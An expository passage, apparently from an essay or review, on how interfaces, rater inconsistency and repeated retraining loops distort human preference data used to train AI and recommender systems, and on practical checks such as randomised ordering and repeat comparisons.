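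The method of collecting judgments doesn't always matter this much. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, ratings and paired choices agreed only moderately on individual examples but led to very similar overall results. Averaging over many examples reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a consistent bias.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed in a controlled experiment that an interface can change the preferences people record. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One route might collect more points straight away while the other set up a better finish. Some people saw the points each route had earned, and others saw how far each fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to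 use these numbers, but their picks moved significantly toward whichever measure was on the screen. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the shift came from the display and not from a difference in what counted as good.

In a smaller test, the researchers changed only the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved picks slightly toward immediate points. A third wording, about better decision-making, had no significant effect. Each group had nine people, so these results are rough.

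The researchers present this as a way to improve training, and systems that learned from the influenced picks usually played the game better. The same technique would work for an operator with a different goal. A company that displays "estimated engagement" beside each draft might collect picks that favour engaging drafts, then cite those picks as evidence of what its users like.

Better interfaces can also reduce mistakes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts chose the wrong option in 10.8% of comparisons when they could explore groups of examples, compared with 12.8% when they saw pairs. The gain was small, and the study could measure it only because its tasks had right answers.

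Some recorded preferences may not reflect any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In a fifth of these cases in one dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

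In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between inconsistency and leniency may partly be an artifact of the scoring, since someone who scores nearly everything as very harmful has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably reveals a real preference. They also say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

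### What happens over many rounds

When a system trains only on people's picks, a slight preference can grow until it determines nearly all of the system's output. Suppose a writing assistant produces formal and friendly drafts equally often and shows them in random pairs. When a pair has one of each, people pick the formal draft 55% of the time. The next version of the assistant produces each style as often as people picked it, so 52.5% of its drafts are formal. After 20 rounds the formal share is about 89%, and after 40 it is 98%, even though people shown both styles would still pick the friendly draft 45% of the time.

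The calculation is the same whether the 55% reflects people's taste or the interface putting formal drafts first.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*) studied a fuller version of this loop, in which people's tastes also drift toward whatever the system produces. They proved that when the system trains only on picked outputs, if one kind of output starts with a large enough lead in both what the system produces and what people prefer, it eventually crowds out all the others.

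They tested this with an image generator that made ten kinds of picture and simulated users who chose among them. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead when the users initially preferred cats. Mixing in outside data prevented this. When 90% of each round's training images came from an ordinary collection of photos, all ten kinds stayed about equally common, whatever the users' initial preference.

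Smaller amounts of outside data can work if the designer selects the data carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture to keep a share of at least 8%. All four fell short when half of the training data was an even mix of outside photos, but all stayed above 8% when a third was outside data chosen to favour them. Whoever selects the outside data therefore has a large say in what the system produces.

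The simulated users had strong, simple preferences, and companies train models on much more than picks, so real systems should change more slowly. Online shops may be closer to the simulation, because they regularly retrain their recommenders on what customers buy. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a shop. Over time, each customer bought a wider variety of items, but customers as a group bought a narrower one, and demand concentrated on a few popular products. A company that looked only at individual customers would miss this narrowing.

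*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which reviews this research, warns that simulation results depend heavily on how researchers build the simulations. No field study seems to have followed a live system through repeated retraining. The closest evidence from real people is perhaps the Music Lab experiment. Songs' popularity tracked their independent appeal less closely when the most downloaded songs were listed first, but no model was learning from those downloads.

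### The case for using picks anyway

One argument for training on people's picks is that the alternatives are weak. Joachims and colleagues point out that clicks cost little to collect, are up to date, and come from the person who did the search. Expert judges have to guess what a stranger meant by a search, and they can't judge every document. When the choice is a matter of taste, such as choosing a letter, no expert can supply the right answer.

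Individual picks also don't have to be reliable. Joachims and colleagues proved that, given enough data, random mistakes don't change which ranking is best, as long as people who look at a result are more likely to click it if it's relevant. In one simulation, nearly 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results, and the weighted method still learned much better than the unweighted one. Even a mediocre estimate of how often people look at each position was usually better than none, since ignoring position means assuming that everyone looks at every result.

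This is a good defence against the complaint that picks are noisy. It doesn't address candidates that nobody saw or flaws that every candidate shared, because more picks from the same shortlists won't reveal them.

A small randomised sample is the most practical check. Suppose the writing assistant showed its two drafts in random order to 1,000 people, and each draft got about 300 picks. The designer would learn that the drafts were equally good. If about 400 of those 600 picks went to whichever draft came first, and about 200 to whichever came second, the designer would also learn that people look at the second position half as often, and could then correct all the other records for position. Including a few candidates that the system would normally leave out would provide some evidence about them too. The drawback is that some users get a worse list.

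The assistant's developer could test whether people are still satisfied with their picks by checking whether they sent the chosen draft without rewriting it, or by asking a week later whether they would choose it again. These checks would reveal hurried picks, but not steering that had changed what the person thinks. For example, if the readers who chose sponsored books had second thoughts at all, it was mostly after they learned about the sponsorship.

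Unaided choices are the strongest check of the three. Some people could describe the letter they want, or write a few lines of it, before seeing any drafts, and the developer could test whether the reward model predicts their preferences. This check is weaker if using the system changes people's tastes, as in Wei and colleagues' model and in the experiments with biased writing suggestions. Long-term users might agree with the system because it has shaped what they like. A fair test would need people who hadn't used the system, or a record of what long-term users wanted before they started.

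Ghafouri and colleagues suggest further tests that take little effort. A genuine preference should stay much the same when someone answers again later, or when the wording or order of the options changes, and it should predict what the person does. A developer could repeat a few comparisons with the options in reverse order and give less weight to the kinds of question on which people change their answers.
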